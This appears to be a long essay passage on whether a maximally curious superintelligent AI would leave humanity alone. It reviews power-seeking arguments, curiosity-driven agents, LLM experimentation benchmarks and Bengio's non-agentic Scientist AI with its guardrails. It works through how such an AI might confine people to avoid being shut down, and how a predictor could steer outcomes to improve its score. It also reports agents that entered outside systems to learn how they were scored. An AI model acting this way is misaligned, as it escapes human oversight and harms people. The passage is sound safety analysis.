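*AI Needs Us?* argues that the AI would still need real people to check its simulations. It might, but it could check them against a sample of people, and it might stop needing even the sample once the simulations were good enough. A commenter suggests the AI could also build thousands of planets and put real people on them under an artificial sky. As far as those people knew, they would be living normal lives, while the AI controlled everything else.

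An AI would have a strong reason to leave everyone alone if it wanted only to learn how humanity would develop without interference. Designers could try to give it that goal. But it would then have a reason not to cure diseases or prevent wars, since that would also be interference. It wouldn't provide the "age of plenty" that Alexander quotes Musk as wanting.

### Energy, instruments and safety

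A curious AI could also harm people while studying something else. Alexander imagines one that has lost interest in people and takes the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator.

Bostrom gives a general reason to expect this kind of behaviour. He argues that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as survival, better technology and more resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. He credits Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would have "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

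Pursuing knowledge can take an especially large amount of resources. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would keep trying to answer this one question if it had nothing better to do. An AI that wants to understand the whole universe has many more questions and could use much larger instruments to answer them.

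In deciding whether to leave humanity alone, the AI would consider what it could still learn from people. If it surrounded the Sun with solar panels, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of the light, so it might leave one while people still interested it. Once people no longer interested it, the AI would value even that small amount of light more than them.

People could also be a danger to the AI. Like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, it would have a reason to protect itself. Suppose the AI expects to learn G bits in the future from everything except people, and there is a probability p that people will shut it down if it leaves them free. If confining them would certainly prevent this but would make them L bits less informative, the AI will confine them if

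p × G > L,

leaving aside what it would lose about people themselves by being shut down. If G is a million bits and p is 1%, leaving people free loses the AI 10,000 bits on average. It will confine them unless their freedom is worth at least that much to it.

Musk wants the AI to be curious about everything, but that curiosity makes G larger. The more there is to learn about the rest of the universe, the more the AI would lose if people interrupted it. This reason for confining people would disappear if the AI became so powerful that they couldn't threaten it. The greatest danger would come earlier, when the AI was strong enough to confine people but they could still turn it off.

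### Would AIs really seek that much power?

Some philosophers think that arguments like Bostrom's claim too much. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. People often argue for one of the weaker claims and then assume the strongest. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

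Thorstad examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an AI moves resources between regions of the universe. The AI doesn't mind draining a region it has no preferences about, and prefers to drain it if the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. Thorstad objects that models like this tend to leave out moral motivation and include little about what designers would actually build. He also cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, without more assumptions about the designers, we can expect AIs to pursue only a few common aims, such as keeping their options open and preserving their goals.

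This is a good objection to predictions about AIs in general. It's less reassuring about a maximally curious AI, which in its pure form wants only knowledge and has no other values to restrain it. Musk may not intend anything so pure, since he told Patel that he would remind Grok "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." If Grok cared about that, it might well spare people, but out of concern for them rather than curiosity.

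Thorstad's distinction is an equally serious problem for the claim that almost any AI would preserve humanity's complexity. Even if people would be useful to most AIs, those AIs would preserve that complexity only if they wanted it enough to give up Earth's resources, accept the risk that people pose and forgo some very informative experiments.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop.

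## What trained systems do when they have to find things out

Researchers can test how existing AI systems behave when they have to find something out, though nobody can yet test how a curious superintelligence would treat people. Some early tests used agents rewarded for curiosity. More recent ones ask a language model to investigate a hidden rule or a faulty system, and record whether it watches or intervenes and how much it learns.

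### Curiosity as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, which works badly if rewards are so rare that the system never finds one. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues added a reward for surprise. Their agent predicted the result of each action, and the worse its prediction was, the larger its reward. Familiar places became predictable and gave little reward, so the agent moved on. In Super Mario Bros., it learned to get through about 30% of the first level without any reward from the game.

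An agent like this can get stuck on noise, as the entropy-seeker did with its die. Pathak and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the agent predict only the screen features that helped it work out which action it had taken. Leaves blowing in the wind would then give it no reward. But in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent was causing this noise itself, so ignoring everything outside its control would not have solved the problem. It took far longer to learn to reach the end of the maze when the television was there.

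Later that year, Burda and other colleagues proposed random network distillation, in which the agent looks at the screen and predicts the output of a second neural network that never changes. The same screen always produces the same output, so the agent stops earning rewards for screens it has seen often. This agent beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are very rare.

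Most current agents are language models that developers train on text and then reward for completing tasks, with no separate reward for curiosity. These models explore if instructed to, or if exploring helped with similar tasks in training.

### Learning to experiment from records

Language models start by learning passively from text, including accounts of other people's experiments, and it isn't obvious that this would teach them to run their own. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents to imitate records of an expert that intervened on some variables to learn their effects, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents couldn't act during training, but when the researchers later let them act, they ran useful experiments on new causal structures. A large language model could do something similar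 after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents will develop strategies that work in a wider range of situations if they also practice acting, rather than learning only from records.

### Watching, intervening or both

Newer tests let language models do the experiments themselves. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave models a table of measurements of four to seven variables and asked which variables affected which. In one version, the models had only the table. In the other, they could also fix a variable at a chosen value a limited number of times, and got 10 to 25 new measurements each time. The score combines the share of a model's arrows that were right with the share of the true arrows that it found:

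| Method | Watching only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Classical statistical method | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Random guessing | 23.6% | 23.6% |

The classical method leaves an arrow's direction undecided if the data don't determine it, then uses a simple rule to choose interventions that might reveal it. Interventions tripled its score. The language models guessed more of the directions from the start and showed no sign of benefiting from interventions. The drop in Sonnet's score could be due to chance, since the test used only 48 graphs.

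When Deb and colleagues gave the language models statistical tools, the models spent more time analysing the measurements they already had and intervened less. They got top scores for not wasting interventions, but their scores for finding arrows with interventions fell to 28.0% for Sonnet and 18.8% for GPT-5.4. A model that leaves a system alone may be making poor use of its options.

Interventions can help language models in other settings. In *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026), a system built on a DeepSeek model tried to find out which factors caused a result. It needed about 3.0 queries on average when it could switch the factors on and off, and 5.3 when it could only observe them.

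Whether watching is enough also depends on the question. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put models in an imaginary laboratory with two crystals that obeyed the same hidden equations. A model could read earlier measurements and adjust the first crystal's properties. It then had to predict the second crystal's resonance frequency and describe which properties affected which.

On problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the second crystal's frequency correctly 92% of the time when it could only watch and 80% when it could also intervene. But its score for finding the causal arrows, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 from watching alone and 0.80 with both. Watching could be enough for prediction because nobody intervened on the second crystal, so a model could predict its frequency from patterns in the earlier measurements without knowing what caused what. Models that could only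 intervene did badly on both measures. They seemed to need some observations first to narrow down the possibilities.

Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On problems with four variables, its predictions improved from 48% correct to 90%, but it found the causal arrows less accurately than when it chose the interventions itself.

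People also seem to learn less from other people's experiments than from their own. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) showed adults a machine that switched on when certain objects were on it. Some participants chose which objects to test, while others watched a recording of someone else's tests. When the machine needed several objects at once, 69% of those who chose identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched.

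Each watcher saw the same tests and results as the person they were paired with, so an ideal learner would have done equally well in either role. The difference must come from how people pay attention, remember or reason. The theory of information gain leaves this out, because it measures only what a perfect reasoner could learn from the evidence.

### Choosing informative experiments

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten simulated problems from fields such as ecology and psychology. In many of them, the model chooses only what to measure, such as the length of a dugong (a marine mammal) at a particular age, so it explores without intervening. The researchers calculated how much each experiment a model chose could be expected to teach it (its expected information gain), and compared that with the best of 100 random experiments.

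GPT-4o came closest to that standard among the six models tested. Larger models predicted better than smaller ones from the same family, but models that predicted well didn't always choose good experiments. Knowing what the problem was about often didn't help. Some models started with a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded equally in all directions, and didn't revise it when the results contradicted it. These models are now old, and the standard used, the best of 100 random experiments, may fall short of the best possible experiment.

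The machine that Samiei and colleagues used gives a clearer idea of how efficient a model's tests are. In the language models' trials, two of the four objects mattered. Under an OR rule, either of them would switch the machine on, while under an AND rule the machine needed both. Each model had 24 trials with each rule:

| | Right answers under the OR rule | Right answers under the AND rule |
|---|---|---|
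| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |

GPT-5 was more accurate than the average person. It was less accurate than the top human participants under the AND rule, but Samiei and colleagues defined those participants as people who got everything right.

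A tester who knows the two possible rules, and knows that two objects matter, can first try each of the four objects alone. If any of them switches the machine on, the rule is OR, and the two objects that switch it on are the ones that matter. If none does, the rule is AND, and the tester can put on all the objects except one, leaving out each in turn. The machine stays off only when the missing object is one of the two that matter. Eight tests are always enough, and a better plan would need fewer.

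In the AND trials that GPT-5 got right, it used 10.4 tests on average, while the top people used 8.5. The eight-test standard is a little harsh, at least on the people, because they learned the two possible rules only after they had finished testing. But GPT-5 seems to have been better at finding the right answer than at finding it quickly.

A designer can also have an ordinary program choose the experiments instead of the language model. In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), the language model suggests new theories when the existing ones fit the data badly. The program then calculates how probable each theory is and picks an experiment for which the theories predict different results, much as KL-KSA would. Murphy reports that this system needed less data than several alternatives to learn about chemical reactions, blood glucose and a simulated nerve cell. The program also fits the theories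 to the data, so better experiments may account for only part of the improvement.

### Stopping too early

Language models often stop before using all the experiments they are allowed. In the crystal laboratory, models could make 12 interventions on problems with four variables and 16 on problems with five. Yang and colleagues found that they left about half of these unused, whether or not they answered correctly.

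The failed attempts usually ended with a theory that contradicted measurements the model had already made. When Yang and colleagues made GPT-5-mini check its theory against its own data, its success rate on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%. That is only about six more problems out of 50, but it suggests some of the failures were easy to avoid.

NewtonBench, a test in which models have to discover altered laws of physics, produced a similar result. Models can't recall these laws from a textbook. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes the test as having 324 versions of the problem, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. Zheng and colleagues, who created NewtonBench, reported that a tool for running code could make the more capable models do worse, because they settled on a passable theory and stopped exploring too soon.

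### Repairing a system with 15 experiments

In the most demanding of these tests, a model had to repair a faulty system. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulated greenhouses, data centres, hospital wards and other systems whose output had dropped for a hidden reason. Each had about 25 controls. The model could measure 400 units as they were running, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It had at most 15 experiments to find a fix.

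The researchers assigned each control's role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses was little help. They also made the correlations misleading. For example, some systems had a control that improved the reported output without improving what mattered. To pass, a model had to recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the best available improvement and give a mostly correct account of the cause.

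GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems on average, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights passed in less than 4%. The researchers also recorded how far each investigation got. This table gives the percentage of 54 systems in which a model reached each stage on its first run:

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
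|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause | 94 | 59 | 67 | 15 |
| Tested it in the right direction | 89 | 44 | 59 | 13 |
| Ran a fix that worked | 50 | 39 | 15 | 2 |
| Recommended a working fix | 50 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Also explained the cause | 41 | 17 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra almost always tested a relevant control, but often failed to find the right setting or the second control it needed. The weakest models rarely tested a relevant control at all. When a problem had two independent causes, no model fixed it more than 6% of the time, usually because the model addressed only one.

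Stronger models generally did better, but being good at causal questions wasn't enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on a companion test in which the researchers told the models what to find out, but it repaired almost nothing when it had to work out for itself what to test. Chance also affected the results, with GPT-6.1 Sol passing in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems on three runs.

A simple classical procedure found a working fix in 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53%. The procedure measured each system once, ranked the controls by how closely they were related to the output, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the most promising ones. It was poor at explaining the cause. Like the models in the crystal laboratory, it did best by using observations first to decide where to intervene.

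One advantage of the procedure was that it kept all its data. The language models had only their latest result and their own notes, unless they wrote code to look at earlier results. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. Poor record-keeping may therefore explain some of what looks like poor experimenting.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that tests whether a system can learn from its own actions. The player sees coloured squares on a 64-by-64 grid and a list of available actions. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that success would require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work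 out goals.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a system gets full credit for completing a level in as many actions as the human standard, a little extra for using fewer, and partial credit for using more. It gets nothing for an unfinished level, even if it has discovered every rule. Pressing a button to see what it does counts as an action, so systems score better if they learn a lot from a few well-chosen actions.

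Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's revised report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gave the best score at the games' release in March as 0.50%. The Foundation's July post *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for that model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the Foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and manages what the model can see and remember. The Foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies.

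On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The model was the same, so much of the remaining difficulty probably came from keeping track of what it had already seen and done. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the repair test when it could see its whole history, which fits this explanation.

The score also depends on skills other than exploration, such as understanding the picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) tests how much these skills matter by rewriting five of the games as short strings of text, though the text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly.

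ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system would rather watch than interfere. Nothing in the games changes until the player acts, so a player can't learn anything by just watching. Mistakes also do little lasting harm, because a player can restart a level. The rising scores are good evidence that systems have become better at finding out how an unfamiliar world works by acting on it, at least when that world is small and mistakes do little lasting harm.

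### Exploring to finish a task

The language models in these tests explore because they have a task to finish. Even *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gives models a changed law of physics to find in a simulated room with three movable balls. If a model investigates thoroughly, we can't tell whether it would have done so without the task.

The models left some interventions unused in the crystal laboratory, which is some evidence that they weren't seeking knowledge for its own sake. KL-KSA would have had a reason to use any intervention that could still teach it something. But the models also stopped when their theories contradicted their own data, so they were often just bad at judging when they knew enough.

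An agent seeking information for a task can still interfere with things it should leave alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that had entered outside systems in July. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how they were being scored.

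In most of these tests, a model has no reason to be cautious, because its experiments can't damage anything that it or anyone else will need later. In the repair test, for example, each intervention uses a fresh batch of units, so a disastrous experiment does no harm beyond using up one of the 15 attempts. A model that experiments freely under these conditions may or may not be more careful with a real greenhouse.

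The companion test by Chen and colleagues comes a little closer to this question. Some of its problems ask for an action that improves one thing without harming another, such as detecting a disorder earlier without raising too many false alarms. These were the hardest decisions for the 17 models, which got 45% to 55% of them right on average, depending on how the researchers set up the agent. They got 71% to 86% right on the other kinds of decision. But the researchers checked for harm only in the action a model recommended at the end, so while investigating, it could try harmful actions on simulated patients without losing points.

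## Systems designed to learn only by watching

A designer who worries about what an AI might do in order to learn could build one that never experiments. It would only study records of the world and answer questions. The most detailed plan for such a system comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI. They argue that to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world ("affordances"), and goals, meaning preferences for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

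One system designed to learn only by watching would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what causes what and weigh them by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short theories. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging over the theories. The two are separate because a theory can be much simpler than its consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on one page, but nobody can compute perfect play. The inference machine could train on examples generated by the world model, so it would keep improving with more computing power even without new data.

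KL-KSA uses its probabilities to choose experiments, while Scientist AI would only report them.

Bengio's team now works on this at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a predictor of this kind would be accurate and safe. They haven't built it, and some parts of the design are still only lists of requirements.

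### How the predictor would learn

Before training, software would turn every source into statements that are definitely true or false. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset would record that the society made this claim, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it. If someone writes that they want to avoid death, the predictor should treat this as evidence about that person, not as an example to follow.

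During training, the predictor would also have to include the truth of each recorded claim among the possible reasons somebody made it. A component called the Explainer would supply other possible hidden causes. The developers would adjust the predictor to reduce a loss, a measure of error that reaches zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior for that dataset and prior.

Once the predictor is in use, ordinary software called a scaffold would select which answers to release. For each answer, the scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a harm the designers had specified. If the increase was too large, a guardrail would withhold the answer.

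The dataset would stay fixed throughout training. If the predictor's answers changed the world, those changes could appear only in the data for a later training run.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world if people read its answers. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this influence can make a forecast wrong or self-fulfilling.

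Suppose many villages are deciding whether to drain their ponds, and a website publishes the same forecast for each village: a probability q that it will drain its pond. If people read that their pond is likely to be drained, they stop looking after it, which makes the village more likely to drain it. The actual probability is 0.3 + 0.6q, or 0.6 if the website publishes nothing.

A predictor that ignored its own influence would publish 60%, and 66% of the villages would then drain their ponds. If it learned from this and published 66% the next year, the result would be about 70%. Repeating this brings the forecast closer and closer to 75%, where it finally matches the result:

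0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75.

In this example, 75% is the performatively stable forecast, meaning it is correct once people have reacted to it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a wide class of learning methods reach a stable point like this if they keep learning from data that their own predictions have influenced.

But the stable forecast may not be the one that gets the best score. Suppose the developers score each forecast by its squared error, counting a drained pond as 1 and a surviving pond as 0:

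| Published forecast | Chance that a village drains its pond | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 66% | 0.23 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The predictor gets the lowest error by announcing that every pond is doomed. This forecast is overconfident, but it makes the villages' behaviour much easier to predict. If the developers rewarded the predictor for low error, measured after publication, they could unintentionally train it to get ponds drained. It would have the same incentive as the prediction-seeking agent that cut the wire to its lamp.

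*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) defines performative risk as the average loss after people have reacted, and calls a model performatively optimal if it minimises that risk. For the villages, the stable forecast is 75% and the optimal one is 100%. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the gap is even wider, and methods that look for a stable point end up with the worst possible performative risk. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering. A forecaster is learning how the villages react when it moves from 60% to 75%, and is steering them if it then moves to 100%.

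Steering isn't always bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict illness partly so that they can prevent it. But doctors choose the outcome they want, whereas a predictor that steers to improve its score will favour whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

### Two ways to handle the problem

Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest asking the predictor about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. It would then answer 60% for the ponds. This removes any benefit from steering, but critics object that it makes the forecast less accurate whenever people act on it. The pond forecast would be off by 6 percentage points as soon as the website published it.

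The 2026 design avoids this by treating the published forecast as an intervention in Pearl's sense, an action rather than an observation. The scaffold can get a prediction of what would happen if it published 60%, 75% or any other number, then publish the number that matches the prediction made for it. The predictor has to model how people react to forecasts, but its training never rewards it for causing a particular reaction.

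The guardrail would then compare publishing the forecast with publishing nothing. Without a forecast, the odds that a village drains its pond are 1.5 to 1. With a forecast of 75%, they are 3 to 1, twice as high. If the designers had listed draining ponds as a harm and allowed its odds to rise only by less than a factor of two, the scaffold would publish nothing.

In other cases there might be two stable forecasts, say 20% and 80%. Both would be correct if published, so there would be no way to choose between them on accuracy, and choosing one would mean choosing how many ponds survive. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm. The system would still be influencing what the villages do, but people could see how and why.

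### What "disinterested" means

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because its training would not favour any of the outcomes its answers might bring about. The developers could not reward a version for the effects of its answers, real or predicted. They also could not choose the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, because that version might have made its own forecasts come true, for example by announcing that every pond was doomed.

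Accuracy alone can't ensure this. One of their examples is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10. This would push the number towards 10 while always giving the right probabilities.

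They use symmetry to rule this out. If the prior treats two possible futures as equivalent, swapping them shouldn't change how the predictor behaves. Up and down are mirror images in this example, so a disinterested predictor that predicts 75% at −5 must predict 25% at 5. It therefore can't push the number up towards 10 from both places, but it could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

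A real predictor would make uneven mistakes during training, so the requirement applies to the training process, which must not favour a predictor over its mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is strong and would be hard to check from the predictor's answers.

The requirement also doesn't cover what happens outside the laboratory. If several companies sold predictors and customers chose the one with the best record, the market could favour predictors that steer, even if no company trained them to.

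### The argument that it would be accurate

Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computing power, the predictor would get close to the Bayesian posterior and would rarely be overconfident. For example, it would less and less often assign a probability above 95% to something when the posterior was below 90%.

This follows almost immediately from their assumption that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people actually ask. So the issue is whether training could do that. Calculating the posterior exactly is impossible in practice, and they don't say how much computing power a good approximation would take.

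They also assume that the predictor can learn what it means for a statement to be true in subjects where it has mostly seen people's claims. They reason that facts make good explanations. If a chemical has some property, this one fact explains what many chemists have written about it, in many languages. That is plausible for chemistry but less convincing for subjects such as people's private intentions, which nobody can observe directly.

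Even if all this worked, the predictor would be only as accurate as its data allowed. Given only snapshots of the two linked switches, a perfect predictor would still give odds of 50/50.

### The argument that it would be safe

A predictor could still be dangerous by accident. Many imperfect predictors have the same loss, and some might make exactly the mistakes that let a disaster past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a dangerous predictor.

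They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training could increase the share in a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one in a billion predictors in each band was dangerous before training, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

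The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, would make all 10,000.

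This number depends mostly on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A predictor might make all 10,000 mistakes because it had learned one false thing, such as that flattery never hurts anyone. If 1% of predictors had learned this, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also recognise that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful mistakes barely affected the loss.

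C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. But a dangerous predictor might have some other feature that training does reward, and nobody knows how often this would happen. Neither R nor C can be calculated in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. The share of dangerous predictors is especially hard to estimate among those that do well, because almost no network with random settings predicts anything well.

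Besides the theorem, they argue that a predictor close enough to the posterior would be about as safe as the posterior itself. This argument doesn't depend on C or R, but it assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be good enough. It might not be, because many individually acceptable answers could together be harmful.

### Who runs the experiments

A predictor that never acts could still help people design experiments. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say people could use its probabilities to do this without an AI agent that pursues scientific discovery as a goal. One way would be to rank experiments by expected information gain.

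For the pond that lacks either phosphorus or nitrogen, the predictor might estimate that watching is worth 0.12 bits and fertilising part of the pond is worth 0.53 bits. It could also estimate the chance that each would kill the fish. It would have no preference between the two actions. If a researcher decided that the fish mattered more than the extra 0.41 bits, they would leave the pond alone because of their own values.

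Now suppose a short program reads the list and always carries out the experiment at the top. The predictor is unchanged, but the whole system behaves like KL-KSA with a horizon of one step, so it fertilises the pond. The choice to intervene now comes from the program's rule, and whoever wrote that rule and gave the program access to the fertiliser is responsible.

Something also has to think of the experiments. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for creative thought that a neutral estimator holds accountable. A generator can influence what happens by leaving out experiments, since nobody can choose a harmless one that it didn't propose.

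A guardrail could block harmful experiments, but it would sometimes block the most informative ones too. Suppose two theories about a new chemical are equally likely. One predicts that it will kill all the fish in a pond, and the other that it will kill none. Adding the chemical to the pond would provide a full bit of information because the theories make opposite predictions, but for the same reason it would have a 50% chance of killing the fish. Any sensible guardrail would block the experiment. People could instead test the chemical on a few fish in a tank, if they thought the results would apply to the pond.

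Without new experiments, some questions about causes would stay open. A good predictor would at least indicate its uncertainty, and people could then decide whether the answer was worth an experiment. Mentee similarly leaves exploration to people.

Leaving experiments to people would also be slow. Critics might reasonably expect that a laboratory whose AI ran its own experiments would learn faster and win any competition. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold could search databases and use other tools, as long as it followed explicit rules. They also allow for a trained component that chooses which tools to use, provided that its goal is to improve the predictor's answers rather than to change the world. But improving answers is itself a learning goal, so the component might have a reason to use fertiliser if its tools included it. The designers would therefore still need to limit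 what it could do.

### When answers become moves

The most serious objection is that a predictor becomes part of an agent as soon as someone acts on its answers automatically. A user could ask what a clever agent would do next to achieve some goal, do it, report the result and ask again. The combined system would pursue the user's goal with all of the predictor's intelligence, even though the predictor would have no goal of its own.

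Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that the predictor is separate from the system around it and that their safety argument covers only the predictor. If the system needs to act, its goals should be in code that people can read, and a guardrail should check its actions. They leave the safety of such agents for future work.

This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in its network, because people can inspect the code and change it. But a readable goal can still be harmful. A program that always runs the most informative experiment could be one line long, and anyone who read it could see that it would harm the pond.

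The guardrail is only a partial answer. It checks for the harms its designers specified, so it won't protect the fish if nobody listed harm to fish. Its design also depends on inaction being safe, which may not be true if the pond is already being poisoned and someone needs to know how to stop it. And a user with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that technical measures alone can't prevent this kind of misuse, and that laws and international treaties would also be needed.
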